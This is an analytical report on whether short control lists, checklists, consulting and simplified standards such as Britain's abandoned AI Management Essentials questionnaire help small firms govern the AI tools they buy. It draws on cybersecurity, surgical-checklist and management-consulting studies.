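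To separate cause from effect, they used an instrumental variable, which is something that makes firms more likely to adopt controls but has no other connection with whether those firms suffer an incident. Their variable was whether a firm had fully implemented a set of government security directives from June 2017, at least a year and a half before the incidents. Of the 993 firms that knew about the directives, 384 had fully implemented them.

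The calculation has two steps. Firms that had implemented the directives were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six controls than otherwise similar firms. The published estimates imply that they were also about 5.8 points less likely to report an incident. If the controls account for that whole difference, the effect of having all six must be:

−5.8 / 15.4 ≈ −0.38

Having all six controls lowers the chance of an incident by about 38 percentage points. For the riskiest firms, which were large, had high revenue, sold online and used cloud services, the estimated chance falls from 80% to 42%.

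The estimated effect is large but uncertain, with a p-value of 0.09 and a 95% confidence interval that runs from a reduction of about 81 percentage points to an increase of about 5. The estimate is also a poor guide to small firms, because the model subtracts the same 38 points from every firm. A firm with none of the risky characteristics had only a 26% chance of an incident to begin with, so the six controls would reduce its chance to an impossible minus 12%.

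The method assumes that the directives affected incidents only through the controls. Gandal and colleagues treat implementation as a sign of vigilance, and argue that vigilance helps because vigilant firms adopt more precautions. But a vigilant firm may also train its staff better or choose safer suppliers, and it probably has more of the other 14 controls. Some of the benefit attributed to the basic six may therefore have come from elsewhere. On the other hand, some firms may have implemented the directives because they had been attacked, which Gandal and colleagues believe makes their estimate too cautious.

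In this survey, an "incident" included failed attacks that the firm had to deal with. Only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm. The study is therefore better evidence of how often firms have to fight off attacks than of how often they lose money or data.

The study also measured controls, not certificates. Its result supports using two-factor authentication, whoever recommends it, but doesn't show that an audit adds anything. This is mildly encouraging for a small firm, because most of the six controls cost little and none requires a certificate.

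### Problems that full compliance leaves behind

Firms can follow a list of controls perfectly and remain exposed. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens et al., 2020) examined three American security standards, for federal tax information, payment cards and the electricity grid. The researchers assumed that an organization followed each standard to the letter, looked for what could still go wrong, and found 148 problems of varying severity. Experts at organizations that used the standards assessed 49 of the problems. They confirmed that 36 existed in their own workplaces and that another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere.

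If the agency installed every security update on the fourteenth day, it would meet the Cyber Essentials deadline, but an attacker who learned of a flaw on the first day would have had two weeks to use it. A manager who knew only the rule might see no reason to install an urgent update sooner, while one who understood the reason for the deadline would install it the same afternoon.

The 148 problems show what can go wrong at a compliant organization, which is a good argument for teaching the reasons behind a list. They are a weak argument for abandoning lists, because they don't show that the organization would be safer if it had chosen its own controls. A firm without a specialist would probably overlook most of the same problems and several of the listed controls as well.

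### Could AI have its own five controls?

An equivalent list for AI would have to work for a firm that can't judge a risk assessment, which is why the British government modelled a tool for small firms partly on Cyber Essentials. The five rules below illustrate what such a list might contain for firms that buy AI. They are not drawn from any investigation of AI failures.

| Possible rule | Could a non-specialist check it? | What it leaves open |
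|---|---|---|
| Keep a list of every AI tool in use | Yes | Which tools could harm somebody |
| Put personal data only into approved tools | Mostly | Which tools deserve approval |
| Give an AI agent its own account, which can't delete records or send rejections | Yes | Whether its work is any good |
| Have a person open the file before rejecting anyone | Yes, from the software's log | Whether that person thinks or simply follows the ranking |
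| Run the same 50 old cases every month and ask the vendor about any change | Yes | Whether the results were fair in the first place |

The best argument for such a list is that small firms tend to use similar products in similar ways. Most firms in the OECD survey that used AI had simple off-the-shelf tools for isolated tasks, so many of them could make the same mistakes. The operations manager could put all five rules into practice within a few weeks without knowing any statistics. A list can also be worthwhile without covering every danger. Cyber Essentials isn't designed to stop a determined attacker who has singled out one firm, but it is still useful against other attacks.

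User access control, one of the five Cyber Essentials controls, already applies to an AI agent's account for the same reason it applies to a temporary employee's. A small firm might learn more about access control from a basic security scheme than from ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework.

Attackers use the same tools against everyone, so a firewall protects a builder and an accountant in much the same way. Critics of a short list for AI can point out that the harm AI does depends far more on how people use it. A chatbot that drafts emails for a builder can embarrass him, but if a recruitment agency uses the same chatbot to summarize CVs, an applicant can miss out on a job. A single list for both firms may be too demanding for the builder and too weak for the agency.

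The right-hand column of the table shows a more serious objection. The agency could follow all five rules and still reject qualified people. An assessor can easily check whether a laptop has the latest update, but not whether a ranking is fair. Adding a sixth rule such as "test your tools for bias" would bring back all the judgement that the list was meant to avoid.

A supporter of the five rules could reply that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't solve this problem for the agency either, and that the realistic alternative may be a long document that a chatbot wrote. This argument seems right for firms that use AI only for routine office work. For the agency, the rules would be a sensible start, but someone who understands hiring and statistics would still have to look at the ranking tool.

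The designers of Cyber Essentials could also start from attacks that had actually happened, but AI lacks comparable evidence because many of its mistakes go unnoticed. To base a list of AI rules on evidence, a government could collect 200 documented AI failures at small firms and repeat the Lancaster exercise, asking how many of the failures each proposed rule would have prevented.

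## When does a checklist or outside instruction change practice?

A firm that seeks a certificate usually gets a written standard, a consultant and an audit, so any improvement could come from any of the three. Studies of hospitals and textile plants offer a cleaner test, because these organizations received a checklist or a teacher but no certificate.

### A surgical checklist in eight hospitals

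*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Before the first cut, for example, the team confirms who the patient is and where to operate, and the surgeon estimates how much blood the patient might lose.

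The eight hospitals were in eight countries, from Canada to Tanzania. Researchers recorded what happened to 3,733 patients, introduced the checklist, and then followed another 3,955. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with any major complication fell from 11% to 7%.

Antibiotics probably explain part of this. One checklist item is whether the patient received them within the hour before the first cut, and the share of patients who got them on time rose from 56% to 83%. At one hospital it rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The surgeons already knew what antibiotics do, but the checklist made somebody ask about them while there was still time to give them.

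Another hospital's results are harder to explain. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, and this hospital's teams completed all six for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, but its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Talking through each operation may have helped, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect). The overall improvement didn't depend on whether an observer was in the room, but unobserved staff still knew their hospital was taking part.

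### Checklists across Ontario

In 2010 Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals before and after each adopted a checklist. They found no significant change in deaths or complications.

| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) |
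|---|---|---|
| Why hospitals used a checklist | They joined a WHO pilot | The province was going to publish their compliance |
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Source of data on complications | Patients' charts and clinical staff | Administrative health records |
| Start of the "after" period | First week of use | Three months after adoption |

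The Ontario data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 20% in the odds of death to a rise of 3%, so "no significant change" doesn't mean no effect. But the data rule out the fall of nearly half that Haynes and colleagues reported.

Neither study had a control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have affected both results. The patients also differed, since about 61% of the Ontario operations were day surgery, where few patients die. But deaths didn't fall significantly among Ontario's inpatients either. In the WHO study, the drop in deaths was clearer in poorer countries. At the four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance (p = 0.18). Hospitals with more to fix may have gained more. But complications at the hospitals in rich countries fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, and Ontario had no comparable drop.

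Bryce Taylor and three co-authors criticized the Ontario study in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* Two of the four had led the Toronto part of the WHO study. They argued that Urbach and colleagues had measured results too early, which is a weak objection, since the WHO study began counting in the first week. They also treated a p-value of 0.07 for deaths as 93% confidence that about 70 people had died for lack of a checklist, a probability that a p-value can't give.

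Their criticism of how hospitals used the checklist is more convincing. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010, but nobody audited the figures. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, also doubted them, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Taylor recalled that colleagues repeatedly had to remind some surgeons at Urbach's own hospital to take the checklist seriously. At a Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory, teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations.

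A rough calculation shows how much box-ticking could explain. Suppose Ontario's teams used the checklist properly in 39% of operations, with the full effect that Haynes and colleagues found, and that it did nothing in the rest:

- deaths would fall by 0.39 × 47% ≈ 18%
- complications would fall by 0.39 × 36% ≈ 14%

The Ontario data are consistent with a fall in deaths of up to about 20%, so box-ticking could have hidden a real reduction in deaths. But complications could have fallen by only about 10%, and even this much box-ticking wouldn't explain that result unless the administrative records also missed some of the improvement.

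#### Training and feedback

Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 reported some special intervention or educational programme. But the province required no formal team training, and either a lunchtime talk or a week of practice could count as a programme. Urbach and colleagues point out that, apart from the WHO study, the studies with large effects had either trained whole teams extensively or used a much longer set of checklists.

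The eight WHO hospitals had a local leader for the project, support from their administrators, and a visit from the researchers. Before introducing the checklist, each local leader was also told what weaknesses in care the hospital's baseline data showed. A hospital that learns 70% of its patients get antibiotics at the wrong time knows what to work on. In Ontario, the publicly reported figure was a compliance rate, which would be close to 100% whether or not staff listened to the checklist. This difference between the two programmes may be important, though no study has isolated its effect.

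Scotland's experience also suggests that the surrounding programme matters. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a research review, describes a study of all admissions to Scottish acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014. Surgical deaths fell by 37% in relative terms after the checklist was introduced, with no similar improvement among patients who didn't have surgery. But Scotland introduced the checklist within a national safety programme, and Longwoods reports that every hospital had a local champion and continuing support, so it's impossible to tell how much the checklist would have achieved on its own.

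Results elsewhere are mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies of the WHO checklist. Of the 20 that reported total complications, ten found a significant fall and one found a rise. Of the 18 that reported deaths, four found a significant fall and one found a rise.

### Consultants in Indian textile plants

A checklist gives people very little instruction compared with a consultant who works alongside them for months. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized trial of such consulting at 17 large textile firms in India. The researchers gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants and compared those plants with control plants.

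Consultants also diagnosed problems at the control plants but didn't stay to help fix them. The trial therefore compares advice alone with advice plus hands-on help. It didn't involve a certificate.

Productivity rose by 17% in the first year at the plants that received the help, and within three years their owners had opened more plants. Quality defects fell by about a third, according to Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of this kind. Firms that received only the diagnosis typically didn't adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings, formal monitoring and defined roles.

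ISO/IEC 42001 asks for much the same routines. After an audit, the recruitment agency would also be in a similar position to a control plant, because its auditor may point out a weak risk assessment but can't advise on how to rewrite it. If the Indian result carries over, the agency will fix the simple problems and leave the difficult ones.

NBER's *Does Management Matter?*, a digest of an earlier draft, explains that the firms hadn't adopted these profitable practices before because they often didn't know the practices existed or didn't see how they could improve performance. Bloom and colleagues concluded that lack of information was the main barrier. Telling the control plants what was wrong did not necessarily remove that barrier, since a manager can know that other factories hold daily quality meetings without believing the meetings are profitable or knowing how to run one.

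*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) revisits the plants nine years after the experiment. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still managed considerably better than the control plants. Two of the most common reasons for dropping a practice were that managers had left and that directors lacked time. Many practices had spread to other plants within the same firm, but few to other firms in the study.

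The trial is good evidence that teaching can change how an organization works and that some of the change lasts. It is less useful for predicting how a small firm that buys AI would respond, because it covered only 17 Indian firms, which were large, and defects in cloth are much easier to see than AI errors such as screening out a good applicant before the interview.

The help was also expensive, costing $75,000 per plant at a reduced rate, compared with $20,000 for the diagnosis alone. The consultants put the normal price at around $250,000. Annual profit rose by about $325,000, so a plant paying the normal price would have recovered it in about nine months. The recruitment agency can't expect a similar return from ranking nurses more fairly, because it usually collects the same fee whichever nurse it places.

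### What a firm has to know already

The surgical teams and the Indian managers started with very different amounts of relevant knowledge. In 1990, the management researchers Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about the subject. Knowledge therefore builds on itself, and a firm that has none may not see why it should acquire any.

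The WHO surgical checklist reminds experts of things they spent years learning and might forget on a busy day. One item confirms that the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, "is on the patient and functioning". An anaesthetist knows why that matters and what to do if it isn't. An instruction like "Test the tool for bias" can't serve as a reminder to the agency's operations manager, who never learned how to do it.

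Suppose the vendor of the CV-ranking tool announces that its latest version "gives more weight to recent experience". A specialist would see at once that people returning from a career break may drop down the list. The manager would probably read the change as an improvement and file the announcement. This is a failure at Cohen and Levinthal's first step, recognizing that information is valuable, and more detail in the announcement would not prevent it.

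A general-purpose chatbot could point out the problem, but the manager would have to think of asking. A written rule can solve this by requiring that, whenever the vendor announces a change, the manager ask a chatbot which applicants might lose out. Following such a specific instruction requires much less prior knowledge than following one like "assess the risks of changes".

To apply the answer, somebody still has to find last month's applicants with career breaks, compare their rankings under the old and new versions, and persuade recruiters to read further down the list. The Indian control plants had access to good advice and still did not adopt the harder practices. Cheap explanations from a chatbot may leave many small firms in the same position.

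Cohen and Levinthal wrote mainly about companies that do their own research and development, so applying their idea to a recruitment agency stretches it somewhat. The agency also has relevant knowledge. Its recruiters know which gaps in a CV are harmless, which is much of what they need to notice a bad ranking.

### Checklists and workshops for AI

Researchers were designing AI checklists well before ISO/IEC 42001 existed. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Michael Madaio, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, Luke Stark and Hanna Wallach developed a fairness checklist with people who worked on AI. According to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, the researchers asked practitioners how they currently found and reduced unfairness, what they wanted from a checklist, what worried them about one, and how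 their organizations might use it. The researchers then revised the checklist with the practitioners over several rounds.

This was a sensible way to make a checklist fit people's work, but it was a design project, so it can't show whether products became fairer once teams used the checklist. Madaio and colleagues also recognized that a procedure alone can't resolve conflicts between values. For example, a checklist can prompt the agency to compare the shortlisting rates of men and women, but the agency still has to decide whether to compare all applicants or only the qualified ones. The manager tried both and got opposite answers.

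Research on the subject has grown a lot since then, though trials are still rare. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies, while only two studies included a controlled experiment.

Deng and colleagues found progress in how developers test for unfairness. In early studies, developers tended to check for it only after a public complaint or because one colleague cared about it. Since 2023, more of them have described established procedures, and one study found that fairness testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where employers helped them learn the tools. But training remained limited, and general-purpose tools and guidelines often didn't fit a team's product. Organizations in finance, human resources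 and health care often formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone who knew how to do it.

Most of this concerns people who develop AI, often at technology companies, and not firms that only buy it.

#### A workshop at a certified startup

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), the most relevant field study, describes a 90-minute workshop at a startup that makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers. At the time of the study, in November 2025, the company had about ten people in development and related roles and already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Simon Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer, which gave him access that outside researchers rarely get.

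The company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hadn't brought its developers into governance. Before the workshop, governance existed mainly in Jarvers's head and in documents that his colleagues rarely used. One of the tasks from the workshop was to tell the team about the risk management the company had set up under the standard. This is only one firm, but it is rare direct evidence of how little a certified AI management system may involve the people doing the work.

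Jarvers had condensed the relevant parts of the EU's AI Act into 14 requirements. Eight colleagues split into groups, wrote down what they already did about each one and what their product needed, and suggested actions. Together they then placed the actions on a grid by impact and effort. Their reactions fell into three patterns.

| Reaction | Example |
|---|---|
| The requirement helps with something we want anyway | Keeping logs, which also let developers trace errors that customers report |
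| We already do this | Telling users that they are dealing with AI |
| This is paperwork for somebody else | Technical documentation and formal risk management |

Participants most valued requirements that helped users or helped with their own work. They rated formal risk management as a lot of effort for little benefit, because they already looked for risks while testing and debugging. That is discouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, which centres on risk assessment. The agency might benefit more from a formal process, though, since its recruiters have no debugging routine that would show them the tool's mistakes.

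The workshop led the company to install the logging software, check its notices to users, and add other actions to the system it used for ordinary development tasks. One participant now saw governance "less like a necessary evil". But seven of the eight still agreed that it competed with product improvements for time and resources. There was no comparison group, the participants were giving opinions to a colleague, and nobody knows whether their new attitude will last.

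The agency could easily copy the format and spare the 90 minutes. Jarvers's preparation would be harder to replace. He had consulted legal scholars about the Act and could explain each requirement to developers, but they didn't gain that expertise from the workshop. An agency without someone like him would have to hire such a person for a few days or share one with other agencies.

### How much a written standard can do alone

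None of these studies varied one condition at a time, so they can't show which condition matters most. Several conditions do seem to help, and a written standard can meet some of them much better than others.

| Condition | Evidence | Can a text meet it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Help from a person | Indian plants with only a diagnosis skipped the harder practices | No. It can tell a firm to get help |
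| Fit with existing work | The startup's developers embraced logging because they needed it anyway | Partly. Only the firm knows when its recruiters send rejections |
| Feedback on results | WHO hospitals learned about their own weaknesses first | Partly. It can require measurement but can't judge the findings |
| Repeated use | Surgical teams go through the checklist at every operation | Mostly. It can say when to repeat a check |
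| Prior knowledge | Surgical teams understood every item | No, although examples and specific questions reduce the need for it |
| Time and authority | Indian firms dropped practices when managers left or directors were busy | Partly. It can require a firm to assign the job |

The evidence is strongest for help from a person, because it comes from a randomized trial. The evidence for the other conditions is mostly indirect. Repetition alone may not be enough, since Ontario's teams reported completing their checklists repeatedly, but patients did not clearly benefit.

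A written standard can reach any firm that can afford it, whereas what the Indian consultants taught rarely reached other firms. Written records might also help a practice survive when a manager leaves, though nobody has tested this. If the agency's operations manager resigns, a successor could read that a second recruiter works on Mondays because an audit found unopened CVs, and would be less likely to cancel the shift to save money. ISO/IEC 42001 requires such records, while the NIST framework only suggests them.

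The surgical studies also suggest a better form for some of the instruction. The WHO checklist applies at moments when a mistake is still reversible, and the team has to speak. For the agency, the equivalent moment comes just before it sends a batch of rejections. Two recruiters could spend five minutes answering three questions aloud:

- Has one of us opened every CV in this batch?
- Which of the low-ranked applicants came closest to an interview, and why did we decide against it?
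- Has the vendor changed the tool since the last batch?

Recruiters can tick off the first question without thinking, but to answer the second they have to name someone. They can do this without knowing anything about machine learning. If they keep naming people with career breaks, they will have found the problem in the ranking tool themselves and can take it to the vendor.

Researchers could test such a checklist without denying it to anyone. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* describes how a trial in two Norwegian hospitals introduced the WHO checklist to surgical units one after another, in random order, until all of them had it. A trade association could do the same with forty recruitment agencies. Each month, experienced recruiters who didn't know which agencies had started using the checklist would read a sample of rejected CVs and count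 the applicants who should have had an interview. If that number fell only after an agency started using the checklist, the improvement could be attributed to it. Half of the agencies could also receive a day's help from a specialist, which would show how much that help adds to the checklist alone.

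## What happened when governments simplified AI standards for small firms?

In November 2024 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted the public on a questionnaire called AI Management Essentials. It condensed ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU's AI Act for small firms that struggled with the originals. Most respondents liked it, but in February 2026 DSIT announced that it wouldn't publish a final version.

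DSIT had planned to turn the AI Management Essentials questionnaire into an interactive tool, loosely modelled on one that prepares firms for Cyber Essentials. But its content was closer to a shortened management standard than to a short list of rules. Many of its questions asked only whether a firm had a record, a policy or a process, while Cyber Essentials sets definite rules, such as a 14-day deadline for updates.

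### How DSIT wrote the questionnaire

The consultation draft of DSIT's *AI Management Essentials* (2024) explains that officials identified themes in the three documents and turned them into questions. They tested a prototype in three pilots with industry organizations, then in workshops with regulators, government departments and small firms. They reached the small firms through techUK, a trade association for technology companies, and techUK's members probably know more about AI than a recruitment agency does.

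The draft has ten parts: a record of AI systems, AI policy, fairness, impact assessment, risk assessment, data management, bias mitigation, data protection, issue reporting and communication with third parties. By a simple count, they contain 54 questions over about fifteen pages. Each question has two or three possible answers, such as "Yes, for all", "Yes, for some" and "Not for any". Short notes explain terms like "data provenance".

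Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, the draft has a set order. Users start at part 1 and work forward, so the agency would list its AI systems before assessing their risks.

DSIT also planned a rating for each part and a set of recommended actions based on the firm's answers. These would have given the agency some of the feedback that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. But DSIT intended to develop them after the consultation, so the draft contained neither.

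Shortening the standards didn't always make them easier to apply. In question 5.2.1, firms tick a box to show whether they design their risk assessments to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". That phrase comes straight from ISO/IEC 42001, and the tick-box format doesn't make it any easier to apply.

### Two parts, question by question

The first part, on the record of AI systems, suits a beginner fairly well.

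| Question (shortened) | What it teaches | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Do you keep a record of the AI systems you develop and use? | A firm should have one, and files on a shared drive will do | The firm can recognize AI inside ordinary software |
| 1.2 What proportion of your systems does it cover? | An incomplete record is a problem | The firm knows what it has missed |
| 1.3 Do you have a process for adding new systems? | New tools will arrive after the record is finished | Somebody hears about it when a recruiter starts using a free chatbot |
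| 1.4 Do you request and receive documentation from outside providers? | A buyer can ask for it | The buyer knows what to ask for, and the vendor will send it |
| 1.5 How often do you review the record? | Records go out of date | A regular review will catch changes in time |

Question 1.2 is flawed because it can make a firm look worse for checking its answer. The firm most likely to answer "All" is one that has never looked for systems it missed. If the agency's manager asks around the office and finds a recruiter summarizing CVs with a free chatbot, the honest answer drops to "The majority".

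Question 1.5 would be better if it asked what prompts a review. Responsible AI UK (2025), a network of researchers, made this point about the matching question on AI policy. Reviews on a fixed schedule can easily miss a vendor's update.

The seventh part, on bias, asks much more of a firm that buys its AI.

| Question (shortened) | What it teaches | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 Do you act against foreseeable harmful or unfair bias related to training data? | Training data can make a system unfair | The firm knows what the data were and can do something about them |
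| 7.2 If you buy AI, do you have records of the full extent of the data used to train it? | The data matter even if somebody else collected them | A vendor would hand over such records |
| 7.3 Do you carry out due diligence on that data? | A buyer can ask for the results of the vendor's bias audits | The buyer can judge an audit |
| 7.4 Do you have processes for complying with domestic and international rules on bias? | Such rules exist | The firm already knows them |

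The agency would have to answer "Not for any" to question 7.2, as would almost anyone who subscribes to an off-the-shelf tool. The draft then sends it straight to 7.4, skipping a note in 7.3 that suggests asking the vendor for its bias audits. A vendor that won't describe its training data might well share audit results, which would be more useful, but the agency misses this part's best advice because it couldn't get the description.

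ICAEW's *AI Management Essentials (AIME) Consultation* (2025), the response from the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, criticizes Question 7.4. It argues that a firm able to keep track of every rule on bias could probably do the same for all its other legal duties, and so wouldn't have much use for the AIME tool.

None of the four questions contains an example of bias. Responsible AI UK proposed adding some, such as an algorithm that refuses someone a loan because of their postcode. For the agency, the obvious example would be a tool that learned to rank women lower from employers' past decisions.

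#### Beginners see the fewest questions

The jump from 7.2 to 7.4 is one of many. A firm that answers "No" to having an AI policy skips the other four questions about it, including whether the policy helps staff decide if AI suits a particular task. If the agency buys all its AI and says that the AI directly affects individuals, it would go through 27 of the 54 questions by giving the most negative answer everywhere else, and 50 by giving the most positive.

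Skipping these questions makes sense for an assessment, since a firm without a policy can't say who has access to it. It works badly for teaching, because a beginner sees only half of what good practice might include. The manager could still read the skipped questions in a paper version, but an interactive version would probably hide them. The recommended actions could have fixed this by explaining to firms without a policy what one should contain.

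### What the respondents thought

DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026) summarizes the 65 responses, 61 submitted through an online form and four by email. It describes how many respondents held each opinion with terms such as "vast majority" and "several", without giving percentages.

| Subject | Views |
|---|---|
| Value of the tool | The vast majority thought it valuable |
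| Structure | The vast majority thought it sensible |
| An interactive decision tree | An overwhelming majority thought it would be easy to use |
| Burden on small firms | Mixed |
| Use in government procurement | An overwhelming majority expected a strong incentive for good practice, but most acknowledged that it could harm competition |

Many of the criticisms concerned people without expertise. Respondents found some terms too technical and some questions too subjective to answer meaningfully. They asked for plainer language, case studies, templates and separate routes through the questions for firms of different sizes and roles. They also wanted more on monitoring AI after deployment and on training staff.

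DSIT's web page for the consultation, *AI Management Essentials tool*, lists the respondents as businesses of all sizes, trade associations, professional bodies, researchers and legal services. It doesn't give the number in each group, so a "vast majority" of respondents could include very few small firms like the agency.

Experts and small firms seem to have had different experiences with the AI Management Essentials tool. Responsible AI UK's researchers didn't find it overly burdensome, partly because many questions resemble those in data-protection assessments. CIPD, the professional body for human resources, calls it clear and easy to understand in *Our response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials tool*. But small firms that tried the draft for ICAEW thought that completing it properly would be difficult and unrealistic, and they weren't convinced that the benefits would justify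 the effort.

The small firms' feedback is more relevant on this point because DSIT wrote the tool mainly for them. But ICAEW doesn't report how many took part, and it has some stake in the result because it proposed that chartered accountants could help small firms complete the questionnaire.

Experts also disagreed among themselves. Penketh (2025), in *BCS' Response*, collected the views of six specialists from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing. Steve Sands and Alan Brown thought the tool manageable. Luke Farley thought it could put off leaders of smaller firms, who might expect from its title to learn how to use AI but find a compliance list instead. Gill Ringland pointed out that the draft assumes a firm has a chief technology officer or human-resources staff. In many small firms the chief executive does both jobs, and Ringland expected them to give the questionnaire low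 priority.

Brown argued that the real value lay in the thinking behind each yes or no. That is probably right, but the draft doesn't require anyone to do that thinking. ICAEW warned that a firm could gain false assurance by ticking "Yes" to questions about whether a process exists, even if the process is bad. The agency could truthfully answer "Yes, always" to 1.4 even if the documents its vendor sent every year were replies to the wrong questions.

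#### Did anybody learn anything?

In ICAEW's trial, a couple of the firms had never thought of having an AI policy and said they would now consider one. This is one small sign of learning, and it supports the idea that firms can learn from a question that draws attention to something missing. But they may not go on to write a policy, and they wanted more guidance on what it should look like.

Some firms found the draft daunting and said that businesses facing legal risks might decide not to use AI at all. That would be a loss for a builder who wants help with emails, but the most sensible lesson for the agency might be to put off using the ranking tool until somebody can check its results.

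The rest of the consultation consists of opinions about a draft. To find out whether the questionnaire taught anything, DSIT would have had to compare firms that used it with firms that didn't. It published no such comparison from its three pilots either.

### What small buyers can't see

Respondents told DSIT that organizations buying AI often can't see a vendor's internal processes or training data, which makes questions about bias and the origin of data hard to answer. Simpler wording wouldn't help, because the agency may understand question 7.2 and still have no way to get the records.

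According to ICAEW, problems start even earlier, because a small firm may not know that a product it already uses contains AI, and some vendors advertise products as AI when they aren't. Firms also don't know what to request from a vendor or what to look for in the reply. ICAEW suggested that vendors share their own answers to the questionnaire with customers, or pay for an independent report that every customer could read. Either would spare the agency from interviewing its vendor alone.

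Specialists have the same problem. Responsible AI UK, drawing on the experience of CENTRIC, a research centre that helps to build AI tools for police forces, reported that developers who build on large language models often can't find out what data the models were trained on, and so can't show that their own tools are unbiased. The agency's vendor may also be telling the truth when it says it doesn't know what data was used.

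The complaint hasn't gone away. Clark (2026), in *FSB Calls For AI “Model Cards” For Small Firms To Lock In*, reports that the Federation of Small Businesses (FSB) wants "model cards" for small firms, which are increasingly concerned about data use, intellectual property and accountability. A model card is a short description of what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it works badly. The agency could read one before buying. However, a card for the underlying language model wouldn't show how the ranking tool scores a career break, so the agency would need one for the finished product.

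ICAEW also proposed adding "I don't know" as an answer, with advice on whom to ask, which would be an easy improvement. The draft gives the same box to an agency that has never asked its vendor about bias and one whose vendor refused to answer. The first needs to email its vendor, while the second needs to test the tool itself or look for another.

### Using the answers to win contracts

DSIT was exploring whether to make companies complete the tool before they could sell AI to the government. Respondents thought this would need some kind of audit, because firms would be assessing themselves. ICAEW noted that the draft requires no evidence, so a business could answer "Yes" throughout even if it lacked the processes. Brown expected superficial answers unless government buyers knew enough to question them.

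Like a preference for certified suppliers, such a requirement would reward firms more for passing than for learning. If the agency could lose a contract by answering "No", it has a reason to interpret the question in a way that allows a "Yes". Responsible AI UK found that this would be easy for fairness, which the draft defines so broadly that almost any firm could claim to have a definition.

An audit would discourage false answers but raise costs for small suppliers. Respondents suggested lighter requirements for smaller firms or smaller contracts, and more time to comply. Sands thought demanding ISO/IEC 42001 instead would be much more onerous. Ringland expected the questionnaire to favour large companies, which could claim to meet international standards while small ones did extra work.

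### The decision and the missing successor

DSIT published its decision on 6 February 2026. It concluded that the tool did not meet organizations' different needs well because it was designed for every size and role. Future guidance would focus on basic governance for small firms that deploy AI. DSIT said it would explore templates and online tools, and consider examples and case studies.

The diagnosis seems right, but it didn't require DSIT to abandon the tool. ICAEW and other respondents had suggested separating buyers from developers near the start of the decision tree. If DSIT had done this, the agency would never have seen a question about the full extent of somebody else's training data.

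Work on a replacement had started months earlier. In August 2025 DSIT awarded the National Physical Laboratory a £67,472 contract to help develop "AI Govern", guidance for firms that deploy AI (DSIT, 2025). DSIT planned to publish it that September, along with a second piece of guidance. No guidance under that name, or any other replacement for the questionnaire, seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

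Meanwhile, ministers made confusing statements about the tool. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra told Parliament that DSIT had "previously published" AI Management Essentials and was revising it (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In December another minister, Blair McDougall, said in an answer about helping small firms adopt AI that DSIT "has published" the tool (Parallel Parliament, *Small Businesses*, 2025). DSIT had published only the consultation draft, and it dropped the tool two months later. When members of Parliament asked about support for small firms again in March and April 2026, the answers covered pilots, skills campaigns and an expansion of BridgeAI, a government-funded programme for AI adoption. Neither Parallel Parliament's *Small Businesses* (2026) nor its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions the promised guidance.

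Other British guides have appeared, each with a different purpose:

- *AI Governance for Business* (2026) gives firms a way to describe and catalogue each use of AI, with guidance on its risks. Its creators applied an earlier version to farming, construction, transport and the creative industries.
- DSIT's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* includes a spreadsheet workbook for people who design, buy or deliver AI products.
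- A free charter for small firms offers practical support with managing AI risks, according to Manchester Metropolitan University's *New charter helps SMEs to adopt AI responsibly* (2026).

Any of these might help the agency, but its manager would have to find them, compare them and choose one. DSIT set out to solve that problem in 2024.

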